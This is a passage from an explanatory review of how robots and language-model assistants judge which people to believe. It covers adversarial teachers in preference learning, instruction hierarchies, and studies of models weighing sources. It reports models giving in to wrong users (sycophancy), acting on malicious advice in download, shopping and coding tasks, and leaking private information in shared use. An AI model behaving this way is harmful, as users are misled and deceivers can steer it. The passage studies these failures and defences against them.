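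Sometimes there is no single right answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to people's judgments of whether chatbot conversations were safe. The method treated legitimate disagreement by a minority as incompetence and assigned too much confidence to the verdict "unsafe". Similarly, a resident who finds the room too warm when three others find it comfortable isn't an unreliable source. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), a method for learning from several users' preferences, can identify minority groups and keep their views separate, which is better for questions of taste.

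### Machines with several imperfect teachers

Robots also learn from people's judgments of how well they are doing a task. In preference-based learning, a teacher says which of two clips of the robot's behaviour is better, and the robot infers a reward, a score for how good each piece of behaviour is. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, added a trust value for each teacher. The log-odds that a teacher prefers one clip to another equal her trust value times the difference between the clips' rewards. The program learns the rewards and the trust values together. It follows a teacher if her trust value is positive, ignores her if it is near zero, and reverses her preferences if it is negative.

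In tests with four simulated teachers, the program learned the correct reward in all 200 runs when three teachers were reliable and one was an adversary that always preferred the worse clip. With one reliable teacher and three adversaries, it learned the opposite of the correct reward in every run. Hosseini and colleagues then tried all 66 mixtures of ten reliable, random and adversarial teachers. The program found the right reward about 99 per cent of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered adversaries, but failed when adversaries were in the majority.

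This happens because, as with Ann, Ben and Cal, reversing the reward and every trust value at once leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so the data can't show which version is right. The program chooses between them by trusting everyone equally at first, which makes its first step a majority vote. When it instead started from an arbitrary reward with large differences between clips, it succeeded in only 36 per cent of runs with three reliable teachers and one adversary.

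A robot can learn more from an adversary than from a teacher who answers at random, because an adversary's preferences are informative once reversed. In a simulated walking task by Hosseini and colleagues, a robot with two reliable and three random teachers scored 263 after 500 comparisons. When an adversary replaced one of the random teachers, it scored 533. The same replacement helped in three of the four pairs of groups they could compare, but the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

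In a harder task, a simulated arm had to sweep an object into a target, and one of its four teachers was an adversary. The program succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the arm was given the true reward. The standard method, which trusts all teachers equally, hardly ever succeeded.

These teachers were all programs with fixed behaviour. When the adversary gave false answers only some of the time, the learning program moved its trust in that teacher towards zero instead of below it, which is the right response to an unpredictable teacher. Hosseini and colleagues did not test an adversary that changes its answers in response to what the learning program has learned.

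A similar idea works for training language models. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on labels from crowdworkers, paid members of the public who varied widely in accuracy. The method assumes that each worker gives the model's answer some of the time and otherwise guesses at random. While training the model, it estimates how often each worker guesses. No two workers need to label the same item, because the model applies what it learned from one worker's items to another's.

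On three sets of real crowd labels, *REALM* did better than every other method tested in all 12 configurations, including majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method where these applied. Its average lead over the best alternative was 2.9 percentage points. But Ghiasvand and colleagues trained only on the workers who agreed most and least with the correct answers, which exaggerates the differences between workers that the method uses. With simulated labels on five sets of questions, *REALM* beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5 points on average.

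*REALM* cannot reverse a worker's answers, because the lowest rating it can give is that of a random guesser. In one dataset, which asked whether a comment was a personal attack, the least accurate worker agreed with the correct label only 9 per cent of the time. Reversing that worker's answers would have made them right 91 per cent of the time.

### Choosing whom to ask

The robot in the tablet dispute could ask a fourth person. Asking takes time, and some people are busier or harder to reach than others, so the robot has to decide when to ask and whom. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes a version of this problem in which the learner chooses the teacher whose next answer should teach it the most. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty for asking. Its program also plans several steps ahead and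 has to earn rewards while it learns.

They tested it on a recommender that suggests conferences to a student who wants relevant papers. At each step, the recommender either suggests a conference or asks one of three professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. One professor answers at random, one is barely better than random, and one is almost always right. Asking takes a day, during which the student reads nothing.

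Across 20 problems, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, the program earned more than versions that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. It also did better when it could choose which professor to ask than when the professor was picked at random, in which case it typically failed to find the best conference. Freedman and colleagues gave the program the professors' accuracy in advance, so they tested how it used reliability scores, not how it could learn them.

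They point out that a less accurate teacher is sometimes more informative. A nearly perfect professor choosing between two papers will almost always pick the better one, whether it is slightly or much better. A noisier professor makes more mistakes when the papers are close in relevance, so the error rate shows how much better one paper is. For example, a moderately noisy professor might choose the better paper 82 per cent of the time when its relevance is three points higher and 62 per cent when it is one point higher.

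The professor in the paper's example is too noisy for this to work. With the paper's formula and published settings, the two figures would be 50.7 and 50.2 per cent, which no program could tell apart in 1,000 steps.

Choosing questions carefully may also help less with real crowds than simulations suggest. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared programs that chose which clips to show people with programs that picked clips at random. On real crowdsourced preferences, none of the programs that chose clips beat its random counterpart. The paper suggests that this was because people in the crowd wanted different things, which the programs could not represent. The programs chose questions, not people, so the result is not direct evidence against choosing a teacher.

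### Good on one subject, bad on another

Suppose the nurse is right 95 per cent of the time about medicine and 55 per cent about where things are kept in the house, while the patient's daughter is the reverse. If half the robot's questions concern each subject, both women score 75 per cent overall. When they disagree about a tablet, a robot that keeps one score per person has no reason to prefer either answer. With a separate score for each subject, the nurse's weight is 2.94 and the daughter's is 0.20, which gives a 94 per cent probability that the nurse is right.

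*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) describes this difficulty for machines that learn from human feedback. How far to trust a piece of feedback depends on both the teacher and the part of the task it concerns. *REALM* keeps a score for each worker on each task, but someone has to tell the program which task a question belongs to. Hosseini and colleagues use only one score per teacher and leave finer-grained scores to future work. They describe a 2025 method by Czempin and others that learns how a person's expertise varies with the situation, but its main tests assumed that nobody was adversarial and used a trusted set of answers to decide when the program had learned enough.

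Some questions are also harder than others for everybody. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, an extension of Dawid and Skene's method that sets a person's log-odds of being right equal to her ability multiplied by the question's ease. Someone with an ability of 2 is right 88 per cent of the time on a question with an ease of 1, and 60 per cent of the time on one with an ease of 0.2. Without this adjustment, a specialist who is asked only hard questions would look worse than a beginner who is asked easy ones.

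A person's advice about a robot's movements may be reliable for some positions of its arm but not others. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) gives the example of a teacher who doesn't understand how far a robot's joints can bend, so her advice is good except near those limits. The paper's program, REPaIR, therefore scores feedback separately for each action in each situation. If a teacher criticizes a move, but one of the robot's most successful attempts included it, the program turns the criticism into praise. If the evidence is mixed, it discards the feedback.

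The researchers tested REPaIR by adding it to three existing learning methods in a simulated sorting task. The critic was right in 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of situations. For two of the methods, REPaIR matched or improved on most of the trust settings they tried for the original method at five of these six levels. For the third method, it did so at all six. When the critic was always right, REPaIR often made the first two methods worse, because it sometimes overruled good feedback.

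Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also ran a test with a physical robot arm, which learned to grasp a cup using feedback from a camera system whose view it sometimes blocked. REPaIR had the highest average score, but with only five runs of each method, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). No person gave feedback in either test. A later abstract by Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021), extends the work to people who stop paying attention.

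REPaIR can correct its critic because it gets a reliable score at the end of each attempt. For example, the arm's fingers close completely if they have missed the cup. A care robot that believes the wrong person about a tablet may get no such signal, or may get it too late.

Separate scores also leave the robot with less evidence for each subject. A robot that has heard forty statements from the nurse may have heard only three about food, which is weak evidence of her accuracy on that subject. It can compromise by starting each new subject at her overall score and counting that score as, say, four answers. If she is right 75 per cent of the time overall and then gets her first three answers about food wrong, her expected accuracy on food falls to 3 ÷ 7, or 43 per cent, while her score on medicine stays the same.

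When someone is wrong about one subject, how much the robot distrusts her on others should depend on why she was wrong. Dishonesty is more likely than ignorance to extend to other subjects, so the robot could keep a separate knowledge score for each subject but a single helpfulness score across all of them.

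## Do language-model assistants weigh people by their reliability?

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Their developers have published rules for what an assistant should do when people want different things from it. Those rules rank people by role, whereas Pepper and the iCub judge them by how often they have been right.

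OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. Each instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. UCSF's guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists the levels in the December 2025 version as root, system, developer and user. Text from anyone else, such as a web page, comes last. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, the model ignores such text by default. OpenAI (2025) also tells the model to refuse some instructions or answer them only in a safe form, whoever gives them.

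Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) likewise distinguishes three "principals": Anthropic, operators (who build products on Claude) and users. In the chapter *Understanding Principals*, Anthropic writes that each warrants different treatment and trust, and gives itself the highest authority because it created and trains Claude. "Trust" here concerns how far Claude should let someone direct it. Having created Claude doesn't make Anthropic right about matters of fact, such as where a sticker is.

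Rank is a sensible way to decide who may direct an assistant. A shop that pays for one can forbid it to promise refunds, whatever a customer says. But if the shop has told the assistant that it closes at six, and a customer standing outside at half past five writes that the door is locked, she is better placed to know because she can see the door, even though the shop outranks her.

The source with the lowest rank may have the best information. A railway's timetable has no authority to give the assistant orders, but it is a better source on train times than most users. The rule about outside text makes sense only for instructions, because an assistant that also ignored the facts in such text couldn't look anything up.

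### Several users with the same rank

Ranking people by role helps little in a family, where everyone is a user. Within a rank, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and then later instructions override earlier ones. Following the later instruction works well when one person changes her mind, but when two people disagree, it favours whoever spoke last.

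Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models as assistants shared by several people. The interfaces had no separate roles for different users, so the researchers put everyone's messages into a single user's turn, with a name attached to each. In one test, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of new models while an engineer asks to continue. Each person has an authority level from 1 to 10, and the assistant should follow the person with the higher level. They found that the models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted, and leaked more private information as conversations went on.

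Yang and colleagues' formula for the general problem gives each user a weight that sets how much that user's satisfaction counts. A reliability weight would instead set how much a person's statement changes the probability of a fact. The two weights can differ widely for the same person. For example, a resident with dementia should have a lot of say over what she eats, even though her word may be poor evidence of whether she has eaten.

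Other work on shared assistants also treats disagreement mainly as a matter of conflicting wishes. *PEC-Home* (2026), a simulated home for testing assistants, includes family members who mean different things by a "comfortable temperature". In a care-robot scenario from *MAP* (2025), when residents' schedules conflict, the robot has to serve them in alphabetical order by name. That is a reasonable way to decide who goes first, but the robot couldn't use it to work out which of two residents was right about a fact, such as the time.

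### Can a model use a record of who was right?

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six language models a task much like the naming experiments with preschoolers. In an invented village, Oren and Teo forecast the river's level every week. A log shows twenty weeks of their forecasts beside what happened. One man is right 18 times and the other 10 times, and Guan varied which of them had the better record. The model then rates, from 0 to 100, how likely a new claim is to be true when one of them endorses it.

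All six models used the record. When asked whom they would consult, they chose the better forecaster in 96 to 100 per cent of trials, and so were more consistent than the four-year-olds in Pasquini and colleagues' naming task. This comparison favours the models, because they could see the log for every question, while the children had to remember. Guan collected no human data on this task.

The table shows how many points more the models gave a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did.

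| Model | New river forecast | Hidden natural cause | Spiritual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The tally described earlier gives the better forecaster an 86 per cent chance of being right (19/22) and the other a 50 per cent chance (11/22). If a forecast is otherwise as likely as not, the probability a model assigns to it should therefore be about 36 points higher when it comes from the better forecaster. Four of the models came fairly close to this difference, while GPT-5 and Llama showed only about half of it.

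The other two columns cover claims about the causes of events in the village, for example that a recurring fever comes from the goat pens or from spirits of the burial ground. Five models used the forecasters' river record to judge their claims about natural causes, but hardly used it for claims about spirits. The low starting probability of the spiritual claims, 7 per cent or less, doesn't fully explain this, because the better forecaster's word would raise a claim from 5 per cent to 25 if the record carried over in full. The models seem to have treated skill with rivers as irrelevant to spirits. When Guan told them to answer as residents of a village where spirits are taken to exist, the spiritual claims started much higher, but four of the five models still applied the river record less to spirits than to natural causes.

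A forecaster's explanation of his success also affected the models' judgments. If he claimed to hear from a river spirit instead of reading a marked post, his equally good record counted for 5 to 18 points less on natural causes. This resembles children's preference for a puppet that had not needed a teddy bear's help. In two models, however, a forecaster who relied on an "intuitive sense" of the river lost about as much, so in those models the reduction may have been due to the lack of a method anyone could check.

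When a model has no record of a speaker's accuracy, it may judge him by whether he fits the subject. In another of Guan's experiments, models rated meaningless statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual leader. In an earlier study, people had given the scientist more credit, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. The models, given the same New Age wording as in that study, favoured the spiritual leader in ten of twelve comparisons. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the models favoured the scientist in ten of twelve. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so the result is weak evidence about other subjects.

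### Speakers with something to gain

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a rational model of advice from people who may have their own interests. In the rational model, a speaker values each outcome as follows:

value = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

λ measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). It resembles helpfulness in the model by Shafto and colleagues, but it can take any value between 0 and 1 and it trades off against money. Suppose a bad product would cost the listener $100 and earn the speaker a $100 commission. To a friend with a λ of 0.8, recommending it is worth 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 100, or −60, so she would keep quiet. To a stranger with a λ of 0.2, it is worth +60. A listener should therefore discount the stranger's recommendation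 but not the friend's. If the commission were $1,000, even the friend would gain from recommending the product, and the listener would learn little from her praise.

Wu and colleagues asked ten models to judge recommendations from four kinds of people, each with one of four incentives. The judgments of the four large models that answered without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o, correlated with people's at 0.92 to 0.94. For three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.86. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, almost entirely failed to account sensibly for motives when advising a user, but did much better when the recommendation was addressed to it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

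A high correlation shows that a model ranks speakers much as people do, but it would be just as high if the model moved twice as far towards everyone's advice. Another of the experiments suggests that models can move further than people do. After guessing a number, people moved about 34 per cent of the way towards a partner's advice and 37 per cent of the way towards an answer they had secretly seen. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave advice less weight than a secretly seen answer, but when they reasoned before answering, they moved more than 60 per cent of the way in three of four cases.

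The language models did much worse with real advertising. Wu and colleagues showed three of them what 300 YouTube channels had said about products they were paid to promote, with the brand names removed. The language models also rated each channel's trustworthiness and incentives, but their ratings of product quality correlated below 0.2 with what the rational model predicted from those ratings. Reminding them to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to 0.31. Part of the mismatch may be reasonable, because a transcript also contains evidence of how well the speaker knows the product, which the rational model leaves out.

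### Following bad advice

In *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had to act on advice. They looked for a safe download among infected websites, picked the best offer from listings that included a scam, and chose which change to accept into a computer program. Another language model, GPT-5, played the adviser, who knew the right answer and either helped or misled them.

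Without advice, the models solved about 71 per cent of the tasks. Good advice raised this to 91 per cent, and malicious advice cut it to about 31 per cent. But the models could tell good advice from malicious advice when asked to rate it. On a scale from −1 to 1, they gave the malicious adviser's proposed actions an average of −0.47 and the helpful adviser's 0.54. The models are a little like the four-year-olds who could pick out the lying adults in a video but still often took their advice.

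Robinson and colleagues built a program around the models to close this gap. One query extracts the action the adviser wants. A second rates that action (*v*, from −1 to 1) without seeing the advice, and a third chooses an action independently. The program then updates its estimate of the adviser's usefulness, λ:

P = (1 + v)λ ÷ [(1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ)]

new λ = λ + ½ × |v| × (P − λ)

If the adviser and the model favour different actions, the program follows the adviser only when λ is higher than the model's usual success rate. This rule recovered 36 of the 41 percentage points lost to malicious advice. Warning the models that the adviser might be manipulative recovered 18 points. But with a helpful adviser, performance fell by about 17 points with the program and about 16 with the warning.

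The program protects the model partly by ignoring most new advisers. If λ starts at 0.5 and the model succeeds 70 per cent of the time, an adviser whose suggestions are each rated 0.54 has to give four of them before λ passes 0.7. In the shopping and programming tasks, the model makes only one choice, so if λ starts again at 0.5 for each task, the first suggestion has to be rated about 0.9 to be followed.

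It also rates the adviser only by the model's own opinion of his suggestions, and gets no information about how they turned out. An adviser who is right when the model is wrong is therefore trusted less, just as an iCub trusts an accurate speaker less if its first teacher mixed up his words.

A model may shift towards a suggested answer without being given an argument for it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026), small models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that somebody "thinks the answer is" one of the four options. They shifted towards that option whether the suggestion came from a professor, a friend or the user's dog, and one model's reasoning included the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition." The professor's suggestions had the largest effect.

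Guo and colleagues then told two of the models how often the source was right. If a model gives an answer a 25 per cent chance and the source then suggests that answer, the chance should fall to 5 per cent when the source is right 5 per cent of the time, and rise to 95 per cent when it is right 95 per cent of the time. The log-odds of the suggested answer should therefore be 5.89 higher with the more accurate source. They were 1.46 higher in Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 higher in Gemma 4 E2B. Even a source described as never right made the answer it suggested more likely.

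"A malicious actor trying to mislead you" also raised an answer's log-odds, on average by about 0.44, enough to take it from 25 per cent to 34. Both models lowered an option's probability when a professor thought it was *not* the answer, but they didn't infer from a bad source that its answer was probably wrong, as a five-year-old does with a tricker. These models are far smaller than the ones behind most commercial assistants, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether larger ones respond the same way.

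### Giving in to the user

The person most able to mislead an assistant is usually its user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. A test that only counts how often a model gives in will favour one that rarely changes its answer, even when the user's correction is right. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) therefore challenged seven models on both wrong and right answers.

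They summarised the results with two numbers from signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions. Sensitivity measures how much more readily a model accepts correct challenges from users than incorrect ones, and bias measures how readily it accepts challenges overall. For example, a model with a sensitivity of 1.6 and no bias would accept 79 per cent of correct challenges and 21 per cent of incorrect ones. A model with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a bias of −1, which is a strong leaning towards agreement, would accept 93 and 71 per cent. The second model corrects more of its errors, but mostly because it accepts most challenges, whether or not they are correct.

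The two GPT-6 models in the test had sensitivities of 1.5 to 1.8 and gave in to a wrong user in at most 25 per cent of conversations. The three Ministral models gave in 53 to 81 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 55 to 97 per cent, and the older Llama 3.3 70B 96 to 100 per cent. When Basta and colleagues only asked Llama to double-check correct answers, it changed just 4 per cent of them, so the user's disagreement was what led it to give in.

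Insisting more strongly made little difference. Models were most likely to give in at the first challenge, and the GPT-6 models gave in less often to stronger wording. Naming a textbook worked better, even though the user never said what was in it and the models couldn't look it up. It made five of the seven models more likely to give in, and made four worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The preschoolers who believed a confident speaker over a hesitant one had at least seen that confidence, whereas a deceiver can easily cite a source that nobody can check.

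Basta and colleagues also tried telling three models to change an answer only if the reasons held up on re-examination. When users claimed authority, the rate at which Llama gave in to wrong users fell from 97 to 11 per cent, but the rate at which it accepted correct challenges also fell, from 99 to 38 per cent. The instruction made GPT-6 Luna more resistant to both correct and wrong users, but no better at telling them apart.

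The same models did much better at following a rule. As customer-service agents, they were allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed that the user had been verified. Five of the seven never made the change in the 960 conversations each had without valid verification, and they made it in at least 98 per cent of the verified cases. Llama was among the five, so a model that gives way on almost any question of fact can evidently still follow a rule that depends on one clear signal from a source the user doesn't control.

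### What it would take to copy Pepper

To keep a record of someone's reliability, Pepper has to recognise her, remember earlier rounds with her, and find out where the sticker was. A language model has none of these abilities by itself, though the software around it can supply them.

Recognizing who is speaking is the easiest part to add. Some smart speakers can already distinguish the voices of people in a household. *Harness-MU* (2026), a design for assistants with several users, gives each user a fixed profile and a private store of information. A fixed profile suits permissions, which users shouldn't be able to change just by asking, but a reliability score has to change each time a person's answer turns out right or wrong. Recognition can also fail if a family shares one account and the assistant identifies people only by typed names, because the son can sign his message with his sister's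 name.

Some assistants save notes about a user between conversations, so memory isn't a great obstacle to tracking reliability, but the notes would need to include how often the user has been right. *COMMET* (2025), a household robot that uses GPT-4o, draws on people's stored preferences about how it should handle conflicts with what they are doing. Those preferences don't show how reliable each person has been.

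The third requirement is the hardest to meet, because an assistant seldom gets evidence of how things turned out. If it uses a husband's advice to tell his wife which bus to catch, it may never get a report of whether the bus came. Asking her would only produce more testimony. A model that gives in easily when users disagree could make matters worse by recording each of those cases as one where the user was right, which would give the most insistent person in the house the best record.

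| System | How it tells people apart | What it has to judge them by | How it learns who was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper | By face | Its own memories of past rounds | It sees the sticker |
| Models in Guan's experiment | By names in the text | A twenty-week log, supplied with every question | The log gives the outcomes |
| Robinson and colleagues' program | There is only one adviser | A running estimate of his usefulness | It relies on the model's own opinion |
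| Shared assistants in Yang and colleagues' conflict test | By names in the text | Role and authority level | The test doesn't require it |

Guan's results suggest a practical design in which ordinary software keeps a record of who was right and shows it to the model whenever two people disagree. The software should also count how often each person was right. When Guan asked GPT-5 how many forecasts the more accurate man had got right, its answers averaged 14.25 instead of 18, even though it had the log. Unlike a chatbot, a household robot can sometimes check a disputed claim by going to look.

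### Two doses for one medicine

Suppose a son and daughter look after their mother. The daughter tells the home assistant that their mother takes one blood-pressure tablet each evening. Later, the son says she takes two.

Both are users, so the assistant can't use rank to choose between them. If they phrase what they say as instructions ("remind her to take two"), a rule that later instructions override earlier ones would favor the son. If the daughter had set up the assistant and had authority over its settings, her instruction would take priority, even if she had never read the prescription. If each spoke to the assistant alone, a model as compliant as Llama 3.3 might agree with both of them, and neither would find out that they disagreed.

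A reliability record does better. Suppose the daughter has been right about medicines 18 times out of 20 and the son 10 times out of 20. The assistant then learns nothing from the son's answer, and if one of the two must be right, the daughter has an 86 per cent chance of being right. Following her would still leave about a one in seven chance of giving the wrong dose. If a wrong dose is a hundred times as bad as the trouble of checking, the assistant should skip the check only when the chance of error is below 1 per cent. To reach that level by the same calculation, the daughter would need 99 right answers about medicines and no mistakes.

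Reading the label takes a minute and doesn't depend on what either of them remembers. The next table compares the three methods in four situations that would sound the same to the assistant.

| What has happened | Believe the later speaker | Believe the better record | Read the label on the current box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The son has misremembered | Two tablets, wrong | One tablet, right | One tablet, right |
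| The doctor doubled the dose, and only the son has seen the new box | Two tablets, right | One tablet, wrong | Two tablets, right |
| The pharmacy switched to tablets of half the strength, and the daughter remembers the old ones | Two tablets, right | One tablet, wrong | Two tablets, right |
| The doctor doubled the dose by telephone, and the box is an old one | Two tablets, right | One tablet, wrong | One tablet, wrong |

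Believing the later speaker works only because the son spoke last. If the daughter had spoken last, every answer in that column that is now right would be wrong. Relying on each person's record fails whenever the usually careless person has the newer information, which is a good reason to ask both of them how they know.

The label can also be out of date. It is testimony from the pharmacist, who is more reliable than either of the children but doesn't know about a later telephone call. If the son says the doctor changed the dose after the date on the label, the assistant should have someone ring the pharmacy or the doctor before it names any dose.

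Checking also shows the assistant who was right, which it needs to know to keep a record of each person's reliability, but it should consider why someone was wrong. If the son misremembered, he should lose some credit. If the pharmacy changed the strength of the tablets, the daughter was right about the amount of medicine but had the wrong box in mind. An assistant that marked her down as if she had guessed would, like Pepper, be recording an error without its cause.

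Ranking people by role is still useful here for enforcing rules. A developer can forbid the assistant to state a dose unless it has read the current label or the pharmacist has confirmed it, and neither the son nor the daughter can override that rule. Most of the models that Basta and colleagues tested followed this kind of rule under pressure, including some that would have changed their answer about the dose as soon as the son objected.

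## What should a robot do about a person it distrusts?

A robot that judges someone unreliable still has to decide what to do the next time that person speaks. In the sticker game, Pepper either follows the advice or does the opposite. Outside the game, a robot could also ignore the advice, check it, ask somebody else or ask the same person again.

### Comparing the responses

Suppose finding the sticker is worth 1 and missing it 0, so the expected value of a choice is its chance of success. An informant is right with probability p, and there are n places to look. The table compares three responses that need no further information.

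| Response | Chance of success | Two boxes, p = 0.65 | Two boxes, p = 0.35 | Ten boxes, p = 0.35 | Ten boxes, p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow her | p | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Ignore her and guess | 1 ÷ n | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pick a box she did not name | (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1) | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

With two boxes and an informant who is right with probability p = 0.65, a robot that follows her advice has an expected score of 0.65. If it can check for certain where the sticker is, it scores 1 minus a penalty for checking, so it should check when the penalty is below 0.35. The limit is the same when p is 0.35, because doing the opposite of what she says then succeeds 65 per cent of the time. Checking helps most when she is right half the time, when it adds 0.5 before the penalty. It adds nothing if she is always right or always wrong, because the robot then knows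 where to look. The benefit of checking therefore depends on the robot's uncertainty about where the sticker is, which isn't the same as its distrust of her.

Pepper's network also gives 0.65 as the probability of following a perfect helper after six rounds, but a plain tally of her six right answers gives 7/8, or 0.875, so a check would be worthwhile only if its penalty were below 0.125. A robot that used the network's figure would accept a penalty of up to 0.35, almost three times too high, to check on someone who had never been wrong.

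With ten boxes, avoiding the one a perfect deceiver recommends raises the robot's chance of success only from 10 to 11 per cent, because nine boxes remain. Following someone who is right only 35 per cent of the time is still three and a half times as good as guessing. In general, the robot should stop following a person only when p, her probability of being right, falls below 1/n, where n is the number of boxes. Pepper stops once a person has been wrong more often than right, which is the correct rule for two boxes but makes it stop far too early when there are ten.

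Asking a second informant helps only if her answer could change the robot's choice. Suppose the first informant is right 65 per cent of the time. If the second is right 80 per cent of the time, the robot should follow her whenever the two disagree, so asking her raises its chance of being right by 15 percentage points. If she is right only 60 per cent of the time, the robot would stay with the first informant whatever she said, so asking her doesn't improve its chance of being right.

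Asking the same person again helps little. Suppose she is right 65 per cent of the time and her errors are independent slips. If her second answer matches her first, the robot does what it would have done anyway, and if the answers differ, it has to guess, so its chance of success stays at 65 per cent. Asking three times in all and taking the majority answer would raise it to 72 per cent. If she is misinformed or lying, repeating the question adds nothing.

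### When the two possible mistakes differ in cost

So far, every mistake has cost the same. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, allow for different costs in a program that handles corrections from a person. It can accept a correction, reject it, inspect the place in question or ask the person to clarify. If the correction is true with probability p, the expected losses are:

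accepting: (1 − p) × cost of accepting a false claim

rejecting: p × cost of rejecting a true claim

A robot should sometimes act on a statement it thinks is probably false, because wrongly rejecting the statement can do more harm than wrongly accepting it. Suppose a visitor says that a patient has already taken her tablets, and the robot gives this a probability of 0.35. A missed dose counts as a loss of 2 and a double dose as a loss of 10. If the robot accepts the claim and holds back the tablets, its expected loss is 0.65 × 2, or 1.3. If it rejects the claim and gives her the tablets, the expected loss is 0.35 × 10, or 3.5. It should therefore hold them back. Checking the claim first is worthwhile if the check is reliable and adds a loss of less than 1.3.

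Cheng and colleagues tested their program in a text-only household simulation. In one example, a simulated person says that a saltshaker is in a particular cabinet. The program has no evidence either way, so accepting and rejecting the claim each have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking carries a penalty of 0.25 and inspecting a penalty of 0.10, so the program opens the cabinet. It finds only a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim. As in the ten-box problem, it still doesn't know where the saltshaker is.

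Each true claim in the test had a false counterpart, so a program that accepted everything would be right half the time. The tested program was right every time when inspection took little effort, but so was one that always inspected. A harder test was whether it could save effort by using counts of where objects had been in earlier games. Across 308 scenarios, it made 4 wrong decisions using these counts, while a program that relied on the counts alone made 32. It also needed fewer actions in total than constant inspection, even with each wrong decision counted as six actions.

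Cheng and colleagues could not show that inspecting was better than asking. A version that had the same counts but could only decide or ask did slightly worse on average, and the difference could have been chance. However, none of the simulated speakers meant to deceive. A liar can answer a second question falsely too, but a robot that looks inside an empty cabinet will still see that it is empty. The researchers also gave the program each speaker's reliability, which a robot could instead learn from experience by keeping a record like Pepper's.

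### Taking over a shared task

Distrust can also change how a robot divides work with a partner. In *The collaborative mind*, Vinanzi, Cangelosi and Goerick (2021) combined a trust model like Pepper's with intention reading, which here means inferring a person's goal from posture and gaze.

Their game uses Sawyer, an industrial robot arm, and four coloured blocks, two on each side of a table. The person has to put the blocks in a line, taking them from alternate sides. Eight of the 24 possible orders follow this rule. A teacher demonstrates each of the eight once, and the robot learns which postures and gazes go with which order.

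The robot predicts which line a new partner is building. If it trusts the partner, or if the line is correct so far, it hands over the next blocks. If it distrusts the partner and the line breaks the rule, it places the blocks itself and explains what was wrong.

The COVID-19 lockdown kept the researchers away from the physical robot, so they simulated it and seven partners, each of whom played runs of 100 rounds. The robot began with four good memories of each partner except one, whom it distrusted from the start. After that, it distrusted anyone whose failures outnumbered their successes. The table shows how often the finished line followed the rule with this robot and with an earlier version that had no trust model.

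| Simulated partner | Without trust model | With trust model |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0% | 97% |
| Succeeds 50 times, then fails 50 times | 50% | 50% |
| Fails 50 times, then succeeds 50 times | 50% | 97% |
| Succeeds 50% of the time, in random order | 50% | 66% |
| Succeeds 20% of the time | 20% | 95% |
| Succeeds 80% of the time | 80% | 80% |
| Succeeds 80% of the time, distrusted at first | 80% | 81% |

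(The paper prints 0.5 as the baseline for the first of the two 80 per cent partners, but the gain of zero it reports implies 0.8.)

Vinanzi and colleagues report an average gain of 33 percentage points and conclude that estimating trust improves collaboration. The average depends heavily on which partners they chose, because nearly all of the gain comes from partners who fail at least half the time.

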